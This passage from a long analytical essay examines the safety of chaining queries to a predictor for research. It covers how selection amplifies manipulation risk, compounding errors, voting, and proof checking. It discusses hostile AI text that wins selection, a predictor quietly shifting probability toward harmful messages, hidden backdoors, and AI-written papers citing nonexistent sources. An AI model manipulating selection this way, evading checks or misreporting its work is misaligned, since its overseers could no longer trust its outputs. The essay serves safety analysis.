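Selection at several steps weakens the guarantee further. Keeping the best of n answers makes any particular answer at most n times as likely, so over k steps any particular series of answers becomes at most nᵏ times as likely. Keeping the best of ten at each of six steps gives a factor of a million. At prior odds of one in a million, the limit then allows almost any level of risk. MIRI mentions a similar weakness, that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends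 quantilization to problems with many steps and gives a reasonably fast algorithm, but it relies on an assumption that costs are independent.

How much of that million-fold increase occurs depends on what each answer reveals about its author. Suppose a hostile AI's text always wins but otherwise looks like excellent human work. The odds then compound as they did when each query contained all the earlier results, and by the sixth step the risk is more than one half. At the other extreme, suppose the first answer makes it obvious who wrote it. If that author is innocent, the predictor will continue as the same author, so only the first ten draws add risk, and the total is about one in 100,000. A real serial chain could be anywhere between these extremes.

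With parallel queries, the risks only add up. In the earlier six-stage example, keeping the best of ten answers to each separate query raises the total risk from 6 in 100,000 to at most 6 in 10,000.

### Evolving programs with language models

Since 2025, researchers have built several systems in which a language model proposes changes to a program and an automatic score determines which versions are kept. These systems are good tests of how much staged selection can achieve, although their models were trained to do more than predict and the experiments don't measure manipulation.

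The best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how it keeps a population of programs, has a language model alter some of the better ones, and scores the results with an evaluator that the user typically provides. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the system found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. It also found a rule for scheduling jobs in Google's data centres that recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

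They also tested a version that gave the model the same initial program every time, so that it couldn't build on its successes. This version did worse than the full system on both tasks they tried, faster matrix multiplication and the sphere problem.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found a much smaller advantage. They compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two simple methods on nine mathematical problems. One method drew programs independently from a single prompt and kept the best. The other worked in rounds and showed the model a random sample of earlier programs that had run without errors, with no preference for the better ones. Each method had $20 per problem. Independent draws matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and drawing in rounds did so on six. These are four of the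 results, where higher is better:

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent draws | Draws in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing circles in a square | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Avoiding small triangles | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Touching spheres in 11 dimensions | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

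AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert hints, so its column is only for reference. ShinkaEvolve ran just once per problem. The sphere problem shows that a search with a small budget can fall far short, whichever method it uses.

How people set up the problem often mattered more than the search method. ShinkaEvolve found the best known circle packing in all three runs with a prompt full of expert hints, but in only one with a minimal prompt. On another problem, AlphaEvolve and all three methods only improved the published bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, where lower is better. After Gideoni and colleagues rewrote that problem to allow a wider class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482.

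Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, reached a similar conclusion with larger budgets. Their most elaborate system combined an evolving population of partial proofs with a specialised theorem prover, and it solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They then gave those nine to a basic system, in which copies of a model worked separately, each revising a proof in response to errors from a proof checker. The basic system solved all nine. The elaborate system was two to five times cheaper on two of the problems, but about twice as expensive on most of the others.

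Each copy of the basic system built on its own earlier attempts, so the comparison is evidence against the need for a shared population, but not against working step by step. It also covered only problems that the elaborate system had already solved.

The design of the search can also matter. In a comparison on scientific data processing, *CVEvolve* (2026) reports that its system had an error of 0.12 on data it hadn't used during the search, compared with 0.23 for OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve, and 0.50 for a third system. The proposed explanation is that CVEvolve's model could inspect the data and write its own tests, while the other two systems followed a fixed series of steps.

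Sixty independent draws raise the risk of manipulation at most 60-fold, while sixty draws in six serial steps of ten could raise it up to a million-fold. It therefore makes sense to try independent draws first, and to use serial selection only if they don't work well enough.

### What an automatic score supplies

All these systems depend on a score that a program can calculate. Novikov and colleagues call this dependence AlphaEvolve's main limitation. An automatic score makes thousands of comparisons practical and catches most of a model's fabrications, because a circle packing with overlapping circles fails however well the model describes it. Staged selection also depends on the score to show which of two unfinished attempts is better.

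A proof checker can't compare unfinished attempts, because it only accepts or rejects. Tsoukalas and colleagues therefore had a cheaper model rank partial proofs by plausibility, clarity and novelty. Among the top-ranked attempts on problems the system had failed to solve, they found many that moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma, which restated the problem in slightly different words. Others relied on "established" results that didn't exist. Instructions not to hide the difficulty this way didn't prevent it. The rankings had favoured attempts that looked close to a proof, and only the checker showed that they weren't.

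Selecting by score also favors options whose scores are too high by chance. When Gideoni and colleagues had systems design ways for a model to answer competition mathematics questions, the winning designs lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy on new questions. Simple designs written by hand lost about five, so harder questions probably explain only part of the drop. The winners also scored lower when retested on the original questions, which showed that many had won partly by luck. Retesting the top fifth of designs more thoroughly before choosing one led to a better choice, at about half the cost of testing every design that thoroughly.

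Building a good score can take a lot of research. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve worked for many months to find the hidden constraints and the scoring that would lead it to valid solutions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes AI safety research that used AlphaEvolve to design about 2,500 versions of a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. It recommends such systems for safety problems that people can express as improving one or more numbers. The researchers still typically had to work out why performance on held-out data lagged behind the score before starting a larger run.

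An open-ended research question, such as whether a proposed alignment method would work on a superintelligent AI, has no such number. Nobody can test the answer directly or knows which intermediate results would show that a chain was on the right track. The user would have to rely on a reader's impression, or on a model trained to imitate readers' impressions. A text written to deceive readers would do best on that kind of score, so selection would come closest to its n-fold limit here.

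Mathematics is the main exception. If a sound proof checker filters the answers, drawing more of them doesn't make a false proof more likely to pass, whichever author the predictor infers. The remaining weakness is that people may ask the system to prove the wrong statement. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that the word "density" was ambiguous in two of the Erdős problems, and that their system had correctly proved a version nobody had intended.

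## Keeping small errors from spoiling the result

A chain can fail even if the AI isn't hostile, because one ordinary mistake can spoil everything that depends on it. As with manipulative answers, if each of k steps independently goes wrong with probability e, all of them succeed with probability (1 − e)ᵏ.

Christiano gave the example of ten decisions that each have a 1% chance of being bad. All ten are good with probability 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, so the combination fails 9.6% of the time. At the same error rate, a chain of 69 steps has about even odds of succeeding, and a chain of 1,000 steps succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. A chain of a million steps would need an error rate of about one in 1.4 million to have even odds.

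Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the rule to find the longest task that a model can finish with a given success rate s:

number of steps = ln(s) / ln(1 − e)

For even odds of success and a small error rate e per step, the longest feasible chain is about 0.69 / e steps. Raising a model's accuracy from 99% to 99.9% per step therefore makes the longest feasible chain ten times as long.

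### When the rule misleads

The rule assumes that every mistake is fatal, but people can find and repair many of them. If a check catches and fixes 90% of the errors in Christiano's example, the error rate per decision falls to 0.1%, and the combination fails 1% of the time. A user who runs a thousand projects in parallel may also need only a few good ones. Most errors then do no harm, as long as the user can tell which projects failed.

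The rule also assumes that errors are spread evenly. In each row below, a chain has 100 steps and an average error rate of 1% per step:

| How the errors occur | Chance that all 100 steps succeed |
|---|---|
| Each step independently has a 1% chance of error | 37% |
| In one attempt out of 100, every step fails; the other attempts have no errors | 99% |
| One particular step always fails, and the other 99 never do | 0% |

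A reviewer who knows only the average can't tell these chains apart. Repeating the whole chain would help in the first two cases but not in the third.

Finally, one error can make the next more likely. A researcher who starts from a false result may draw several false conclusions from it. Exposure alone to earlier mistakes can also make a language model more likely to make new ones, even when the next step is no harder.

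### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

The researchers tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting every total right through turn 15. Under the simple rule, that would mean an average error rate of at least 4.5% per turn, far above its first-turn rate.

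One possible cause was that the growing conversation made the task harder. To separate this from the effect of earlier mistakes, the researchers rewrote the models' past answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Length was hardly a problem for three much larger models, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which were nearly perfect at turn 100 when all the earlier answers were right. But they also got worse as the number of mistakes increased.

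Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models learn to produce the most likely continuation, and a record full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely. If so, the effect should be a particular concern with a pure predictor. A document with several errors was probably written by somebody careless, so an accurate prediction of the next page would contain errors too, and the user would get worse research.

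The researchers tried several remedies:

- Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning made them less inclined to continue a pattern, or because the setup removed their earlier reasoning from the conversation.
- Prompting ordinary models to write out their steps did not remove the effect.
- Telling models to recheck their previous total gave mixed results. Gemma3 models did better at first but ran out of room sooner, and Qwen3 reasoning models often made new arithmetic errors while checking.
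- Showing a model only its most recent turns helped considerably.

The first remedy requires training that goes beyond prediction, so a predictor may not be able to use it. The last remedy works without such training and also makes each query's condition more plausible. But it worked here because the latest total contains everything the next step needs, which is rarely true of research. A user who has to pass on a long record should correct it first, because large models did well when the record was accurate.

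Adding numbers is an artificial task, so the researchers also read existing annotations of failed attempts on three more realistic tests of AI agents. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled this effect, for example because an agent kept repeating an earlier mistake. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective.

Reasoning also greatly increased how many steps a model could do in a single turn. Even the largest models could not add more than six numbers at once with 80% accuracy without it. GPT-5 with reasoning managed 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the simple rule, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps. That rate was very low for 2025, but still about 140 times too high for an even chance of finishing a million steps without an error.

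### Using several copies to outvote an error

Computer engineers have long built reliable systems from unreliable parts by doing the same calculation several times and taking a majority vote. Christiano's version of this idea, reliability amplification, uses several copies of a system that usually works to build one that fails less often. In the basic scheme, three copies discuss a decision and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among those with the most votes.

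In the simplest case, three copies answer independently, each with a 1% chance of error, and the vote fails if at least two are wrong. There are three ways for exactly two copies to be wrong and one way for all three to be:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

This is an error rate of about 0.03%. A chain of ten such decisions fails 0.3% of the time, compared with 9.6% without voting.

Voting on every decision is also more reliable than voting once at the end. If three copies each make all ten decisions alone and then vote on the final result, each copy fails 9.6% of the time and the vote fails 2.6% of the time. That is almost nine times the failure rate of voting on every decision, which takes the same number of answers.

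Christiano wanted to alternate this with capability amplification, which multiplies the error rate each time. Voting roughly squares the error rate, which more than offsets the multiplication if the rate is small enough. If every round votes on ten decisions and combines them, an initial error rate of 1% falls to 0.3% after one round and to less than 0.03% after two. An initial rate of 5% rises to 7% after one round and keeps rising. In this example, the error rate falls only if it starts below about 3.5%.

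All these figures depend on independent errors. If the three copies make the same mistake on the same questions, they agree on the wrong answer and voting achieves nothing. Often only some of the errors will be shared:

| Share of the 1% error rate that is common to all three copies | Chance that a vote fails | Chance that at least one of ten votes fails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| One tenth | 0.12% | 1.2% |
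| Half | 0.51% | 5% |
| All | 1% | 9.6% |

If the copies share even a tenth of their errors, the vote fails four times as often. Adding more copies would help little, because the failure rate can't fall below the 0.1% rate of shared errors.

Several answers from one predictor are partly independent, because the predictor draws each at random. A majority vote among them therefore protects against slips that occur in one draw and not in the next. It doesn't protect against a false belief that appears in every draw, or against a mistake that most human researchers would make, because a predictor of human work would make that mistake most of the time and the vote would favour it.

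Copies can also fail to agree when they are right. Christiano imagined a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each copy picks an answer at random. If the copies with good answers can't recognise one another's answers as good, there may be no way to get the error rate below 1%. Research is often like this, because two competent teams given the same problem rarely write the same paper. A user can count the copies' votes on narrow questions, such as whether a certain theorem holds, but not on which of three research programmes is correct.

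### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) gave the most striking demonstration of voting so far in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of 20 disks takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. Earlier experiments had found that leading models could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but not with many more.

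Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special training in reasoning, for every move. Each call received the positions of the disks, the previous move and a simple rule for choosing the next one. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model had to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it had to make the only legal move that didn't involve the smallest disk. The model returned its move and the new positions, which went to the next call.

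For each move, the system kept asking for answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. For example, if the votes are A, A, B, A, A, A leads by one, two, one, two and then three, so it wins after five votes.

The reliability of this rule is easy to work out. Suppose each answer is right with probability p and, as the worst case, all the wrong answers agree. For any series of votes that makes the right answer win by k, there is a mirror image in which the right and wrong votes change places and the wrong answer wins. The first series has k more right votes than wrong ones, which makes it (p / (1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so it also gives the odds that the vote picks the right answer:

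odds of a correct vote = (p / (1 − p))ᵏ

Short answers from GPT-4.1 mini were wrong on the order of once in 1,000 times. At exactly that rate, the odds for a single answer are 999 to 1, and each extra vote of lead multiplies them by 999:

| Required lead | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of finishing without an error |
|---|---|---|
| One vote | 1 in 1,000 | Almost zero |
| Two votes | 1 in 1 million | 35% |
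| Three votes | 1 in 1 billion | 99.9% |

With a lead of three, solving the puzzle therefore goes from practically impossible to almost certain, using about three answers per move. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a lead of four would be enough for a task a thousand times as long. In the real run, the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

The calculation assumes very small steps. If each call had to produce 10,000 moves, two calls would rarely produce exactly the same series, and the system would need more than 10,000 times as much computing to find a winner. A query about five years of research is a far larger step than any of these, so the method can't be applied directly to the answers in a chain.

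Tower of Hanoi also avoids a difficulty that Christiano foresaw in long tasks. Three copies may agree that a project is going well but each have a different plan for finishing it. Once the group chooses one copy's next step, only that copy knows how to continue, and the other two can no longer correct it. Christiano thought the copies would need a shared plan that any of them could follow. In the puzzle, any new call needs only the positions of the disks and the previous move to continue. A research team would have to write down its reasons, the approaches it had rejected and what it planned to try next.

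Even in this uniform task, the errors weren't fully independent. One move needed 18 votes, so at least eight of the answers were wrong. If every answer had a one in 1,000 chance of error, there would be almost no chance of this happening even once in a million moves. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in all the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues show for this move, the model mistook the bottom disk of one peg for the top one. Right answers only slightly outnumbered wrong ones, but by enough for the vote to succeed.

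The researchers reduced such shared errors by discarding any answer that was too long or had the wrong format, instead of repairing it. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, often because the model's reasoning had become confused and circular. Discarding these answers had little effect on the average error rate, since there were few of them, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

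An ordinary computer program can solve the puzzle perfectly, and Meyerson and colleagues gave the model the strategy and the division into steps in advance. The experiment therefore shows only that a system can reliably carry out a very long plan it is given. In a preliminary test, they also had models choose how to split a problem, with votes on each choice. This system multiplied five-digit numbers without errors and got 95% of six-digit multiplications right.

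### A few hard steps can defeat a vote

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried much the same voting method on a puzzle with far fewer moves and found that it soon failed. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue checkers start at opposite ends of a row with one empty space between them, and the player has to swap the two groups by sliding and jumping. The shortest solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, which is only 168 for 12 checkers on each side.

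The models again received a winning strategy and made one move per call. OpenAI's o4-mini was almost never wrong on most moves. But with 12 or more checkers on each side, it got a few moves wrong more than half the time, usually because it miscounted a long block of same-coloured checkers. GPT-5.2 had the same problem with 15 on each side, where it tended to add a checker.

Voting makes errors more likely on a move that the model usually gets wrong. Suppose the model is right 40% of the time on one move and always right on the other 167. With a required lead of three, the odds of a correct vote are (0.4 / 0.6)³, which is a probability of about 23%. With a required lead of ten, the probability is below 2%. The average error rate across all 168 moves is still only 0.36%, and a reviewer who assumed this rate for every move would calculate that voting was practically certain to succeed.

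A reader of Christiano's proposal had raised this objection in principle, pointing out that if the system is very likely to fail on some questions, voting makes it even more likely to fail on them. The guarantee requires the system to have a small chance of error on every question, not just on average.

LEAD, the method that Pushkin and Abbé propose, gives the model more context when it seems to be in difficulty. It first asks for several independent answers and accepts them if they all agree. If they don't, it has the model predict eight moves ahead, starting from both the current position and the one before it. It discards any prediction that conflicts with moves already made, then takes a vote on the next move. These are the results for o4-mini, with 50 attempts for each success rate:

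| Method | Success with 11 checkers per side | Success with 12 checkers per side | Tokens per solution with 12 per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per move | 14% | 0% | 380,000 |
| Voting on each move | 76% | 16% | 1.3 million |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% | 5.6 million |

The most useful part was combining predictions from different starting positions. Without it, success with 12 checkers per side fell from 56% to 4%. On the hardest move for GPT-5.2 with 15 per side, the model was right half the time when it started at that move, and every time in the sample when it started two moves earlier and worked up to it. Changing the starting point made the errors less alike, which asking again from the same point could not do.

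A user could apply this to a chain by approaching an important question in several ways, such as asking one predicted community to prove a claim and another to look for a counterexample. Using different predictors might help too. Pushkin and Abbé found that the hard moves differed greatly between models, so a vote among models might correct one model's systematic mistakes. Predictors trained on the same internet could still make many of the same errors about science.

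LEAD also supports including more context in each query, while Sinha and colleagues' results favour including less. Both results make sense if the effect of context depends on whether it is correct. LEAD keeps only predictions that agree with moves it has already accepted, and GPT-5.2 became very accurate once its first predicted move was right. But if an accepted move is wrong, the method can't go back and change it. In a serial chain, more context can also make a manipulative author more likely, so a user can't freely add context to improve accuracy.

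Agreement between copies doesn't prove that an answer is correct either. With 17 checkers per side, GPT-5.2 often gave the same wrong answer 17 times in a row, and Pushkin and Abbé had to compare 70 answers to make disagreement likely. If every copy makes the same error, only an outside check can reveal it.

### Steps that a program can check

If a program can recognise a right answer, the model doesn't have to be right most of the time. The user can keep asking until an answer passes, which takes two attempts on average if the model is right 50% of the time and 100 if it is right 1% of the time. With a perfect check, the accepted answer is always correct, whereas a vote among answers that are each right 1% of the time would almost always pick a wrong one.

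An imperfect check is much less useful on hard steps. Suppose it accepts every right answer and also accepts wrong ones with probability f. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is then:

(1 − p) × f / (p + (1 − p) × f)

If the check accepts 1% of wrong answers and the model is right half the time, about 1% of accepted answers are wrong. If the model is right only 1% of the time, about half of accepted answers are wrong. The quality of the check therefore matters most at steps where the model is rarely right, which are also the steps where voting fails.

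Mathematical proof is the best example of a task whose steps can be checked almost perfectly. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in enough detail that a computer can verify every step. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995, but mathematicians expected rewriting the proof for a computer to take years. Dozens of agents based on Anthropic's Claude did it in 11 days. The computer-checked proof has about 13 million lines of Lean and depends on some 29,500 intermediate theorems.

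If those theorems had been unchecked steps in a chain, an error rate of one in 1,000 would have left almost no chance of a sound proof. A 50% chance would have required an error rate of about one in 43,000. But Lean checked each proof, so the agents' failed attempts took extra time but couldn't make the result wrong, however many there were.

Checking alone wasn't enough to organise the work. In the first attempts, the agents soon lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after the team switched to Prove2Me, a platform that Columbia University's DAPLab helped build. It organises a proof as a unified tree of statements linked by Lean proofs (DAPLab, 2026). An agent can prove one statement by assuming others, while different agents prove those. An agent can use a theorem knowing only its statement, not its proof, so a change in one proof doesn't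 disturb the rest.

This is factored cognition on a large scale, with trees much deeper than Ought's. Arguments with a missing piece sometimes misled Ought's judges, but in Lean such a proof doesn't compile.

Lean can't tell whether an unproved statement is true, and an agent could waste days trying to prove a false one, so other agents usually reviewed each statement first. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* records several false statements that the reviewers found and some that they missed. On the last day, one agent approved a lemma after arguing that a certain case would work, and another agent found a counterexample by calculating that case. On the ninth day, agents found a false statement at 10:10 a.m., corrected it, and completed the whole branch of the proof before 1 p.m.

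The combined proof also needed its own check, because the platform had verified each theorem separately, assuming that the statements it used were true. Two theorems that each relied on the other could therefore both pass. The team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform, checked that there were no circular dependencies, and built everything as a single project. A separate tool confirmed that the final statement was the intended one, and a second, independently written checker accepted the whole proof. A user who combines answers from many queries likewise needs to check both the individual answers and how they fit together.

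In October 2026, Axiom Math published an even larger example, a formalization of the classification of finite simple groups. This theorem lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, the mathematical objects that describe symmetry. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. The company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

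The project also showed that a long chain can survive an error if people can repair it. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports a flaw in the published argument for one important step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. The step could be proved another way, so the classification stands, although the simple rule would count the entire proof as a failure.

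The agents in both projects were not conditioned predictors. Anthropic's agents used a general-purpose research model that developers had trained well beyond prediction, and they pursued a goal over many days. The success of both projects is evidence that many checked steps can produce a sound result, but not that a predictor would give safe answers. The agents also followed proofs that people had already found. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, the mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same work thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what formalisation can now do.

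But the same kind of checking can help with new work. Anthropic reports that Claude has often written formal proofs alongside its recent original results and seems to use the unfinished proofs to test its ideas. A user could likewise ask a predictor for proofs in Lean.

### Research that is only partly checkable

Most research has no equivalent of Lean, and automated systems that carry out whole projects make errors that carry over from one stage to the next. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) describes an audit of 75 AI-written papers on five problems in computer systems design. In the worst system's papers, 21% of the references were to papers that don't exist. Some papers described sophisticated methods, such as a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver", when their code used a simple rule of thumb.

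Such errors would build up quickly in a chain. If a later query relied on five references picked at random from the worst system's papers, all five would be real about 31% of the time. A false description of a method could do more damage, because later researchers would build on a technique that nobody had tested.

Google's system, which Meng and Pfister present in the same work, links every claim to evidence when it makes the claim. References must come from a search of real papers, and reported scores must match a record that the system can't edit. A separate component compares each claim with its source and weakens any claim that overstates it. In the audit, none of this system's references were invented and all of its scores could be reproduced. Its descriptions also matched its code better than those of the other systems, although language models made that judgement. Google designed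 both the system and the audit, so the comparison may emphasise the kinds of error that the system was built to avoid.

These checks show that a source exists, that a program produces a certain score and that a paper describes the program correctly. A chain could pass all of them and still be wrong about the main question, because they don't show that the experiment was a good test of the idea or that the conclusion will hold elsewhere.

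Checking only some of the steps still helps, because it leaves fewer places for errors to build up. Suppose a project depends on ten conclusions, each with an independent 5% chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are right is about 60%. If programs can reliably check eight of them and the user repeats any that fail, that chance rises to about 90%, and the user can concentrate on the other two.

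In alignment research, one of those two is likely to be whether a formal definition captures what people want from an AI system. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a tool could compare the final statement with one mathematicians had already agreed on. There is no agreed statement of what it means for an AI to be aligned, so a chain could produce a valid proof about the wrong property.

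## Judging whether the whole chain is safe

Every step of a chain can pass inspection while the result is still unsafe, as when a proof is valid but proves the wrong property. Safety engineers know the same problem from ordinary technology. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies their work to AI, explains that accidents can happen even when every component follows its specification, because a system's behaviour also depends on how the components interact.

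*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that knowing whether each AI agent is safe isn't enough to determine whether a group of them is safe. For example, agent A₁ could be safe with B₂, and A₂ with B₁, while A₁ and B₁ are unsafe together because each holds half of the same password. No list of safe agents could account for this, because the two safe pairs would put all four agents on the list, and A₁ and B₁ would then count as safe together.

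Parts that are safe in every pair can still be unsafe together. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) studied updates to harnesses, the software that connects a language model to its tools. For each set of three updates, the researchers tested all eight combinations, from no updates to all three. In some sets, only the combination of all three caused a safety violation. A program with 20 components has 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, so testing the whole program as it will run is more practical than testing every combination.

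People can also combine harmless-looking parts into something harmful. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents may together reach a forbidden goal that neither could reach alone.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Christiano's reply

A reviewer who approves a chain because its parts are safe is therefore making a further assumption. In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, asked Christiano what that assumption was for amplification.

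Yudkowsky used the philosopher John Searle's story of a person who speaks only English but answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. The system as a whole may understand Chinese, but the person doesn't, so they can't order the food they like in Chinese. In Christiano's system, nobody would see the overall picture. Yudkowsky thought the helpers' good intentions would have as little effect on the system's behaviour as the English speaker's taste in food.

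Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives. Suppose each helper starts the day knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening. Yudkowsky couldn't see how such helpers would invent the method unless they were in effect carrying out the steps of a powerful program that none of them understood. Even if they were free to refuse a step, they wouldn't know when to do so, because they couldn't tell whether the program was using the method for good or ill.

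Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming that good parts make a good whole. He thought a system becomes misaligned only if something in it is optimising for the wrong thing. He planned to start with weak agents that contain no such optimisation, combine them in a way that improves their abilities without introducing any, and repeat.

Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed that well-meaning agents can carry out a harmful search. Yudkowsky's example was a large group of helpers that together search for whatever output they rate most highly. He expected the search to find ways of manipulating them. Christiano accepted that this would put the plan "back to square one". They disagreed about whether people can split up difficult thinking without needing such a search, and Christiano wanted to settle this with experiments on simple tasks. Ought's experiments tested whether people could split up work,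 but not whether a harmful search would appear when they did.

In a later discussion, a critic objected that pressure towards misalignment always exists, even between an employer and an employee. Christiano answered that removing the pressure was his goal and not something he claimed to have done. He named three ways it could arise, and each has a counterpart in a chain:

- People may deliberately run powerful searches to stay competitive. A predicted research community might do the same, and report results from an AI that it built and didn't understand.
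- Ideas may spread because they are good at spreading, not because they are true. This could happen in a serial chain, where each answer influences the next.
- A helper may start to pursue a harmful goal, either at random or in response to an unusual message. In a chain, this would include an answer that the predictor attributes to a hostile AI.

The critic was not satisfied, and thought that Christiano was still assuming an environment free of adversaries.

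This objection applies less to a chain with a few large queries, because a predicted community can understand its own research. Yudkowsky accepted that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos would ease the difficulty. But the objection still applies to the user, because if they combine twenty results without understanding them, nobody knows what the combination will do.

### When one part knows more than the whole

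Christiano later tried to define what would protect a tree of delegated questions from a goal-directed process inside it. The process could mislead the tree only if it had information that the tree lacked, so he wanted a system at least as well informed as any simpler computation inside it. He called this property ascription universality.

Let C be the suspicious computation, and let A be a version of the question-answering system that is slightly more powerful than C. Somebody judging the two has their own expectations, written E. The judge can interpret C's behaviour in any reasonable way to work out what C "believes". A is better informed than C if, for every quantity X and every simple fact F about their beliefs:

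E[X given F] = E[A's estimate of X, given F]

So if the judge learns that A's estimate is 10 and C's is 20, the judge should still expect about 10. In one of Christiano's examples, C proposes a computer design with a hidden backdoor. A will know about the backdoor if it would work, and will also know if C instead exploits a blind spot in A's reasoning.

The definition has several weaknesses. It depends on what the judge already knows, so a system could be universal from one person's point of view but not another's. Christiano also expected people to behave badly if they could receive arbitrarily complicated messages, so he wanted to limit what each helper reads. But a person who reads only short messages can't use everything they know. One reader asked why anyone should trust a judgement made from such a limited position, and Christiano said he expected to change the definition. He presented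 it as preliminary and didn't prove that any real system meets it.

Another difficulty is that someone who searches through enough computations may find one that tricks A. Christiano's answer was to treat the whole search as the computation C. In a chain, a reviewer who receives the best of 1,000 drafts should therefore examine how the program produced and compared all 1,000, as well as the draft it chose.

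An ordinary predictor is poorly suited to this kind of check. If it attributes an answer to a hostile AI, it may attribute the replies to follow-up questions to the same AI. A user who asks whether the answer is safe would then get a prediction of what that AI would say about its own work.

### How small departures add up

Yudkowsky did see a great advantage in imitating people. It is easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but hard to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send phone signals. A perfect imitation of a trustworthy programmer would give its programs only the properties that the programmer would. But real imitations are imperfect, and he asked how quickly this protection weakens as the imitation gets worse.

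Christiano imagined an organisation that passes around a quadrillion messages and where an attacker could corrupt a billion of them. A dishonest predictor could prepare for the attack by moving one millionth of its probability from honest messages to harmful ones. A million comparisons with real human messages would reduce the odds in the predictor's favour by a factor of only about 2.7, and it would take seven million to make the odds 1,000 to 1 against it. He thought that better mathematics could make the test far more efficient.

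The usual measure of the difference between two predictors, P and Q, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(P, Q) = sum over every possible outcome y of P(y) × ln(P(y) / Q(y))

The KL divergence of P from Q measures the average strength of the evidence, in nats, that an outcome came from P and not Q. For a series of steps, the total divergence is the expected sum of the divergences at each step.

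For example, a coin that lands heads 57% of the time differs from a fair coin by about 0.01 nats per flip, so a reviewer who examined each flip separately would never notice the bias. Over 1,000 flips, the total divergence is about 10 nats, and a fair coin would give 570 or more heads in fewer than one in 100,000 such runs.

By the same measure, imposing a condition with plausibility x in a chain produces a divergence of ln(1 / x). In the six-stage example, each condition has a plausibility of 0.1 and adds 2.3 nats, for a total of 13.8. A divergence of 10 nats is enough to make a 1-in-22,000 event certain, or to raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to about 76%. A chain can therefore end up far from anything in the training data even though each departure was small.

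A small total divergence limits the danger, because it prevents very unlikely outcomes from becoming common. Developers rely on this when they penalise a model for straying from the original predictor during reinforcement learning.

### Why staying close to an imitator may not be enough

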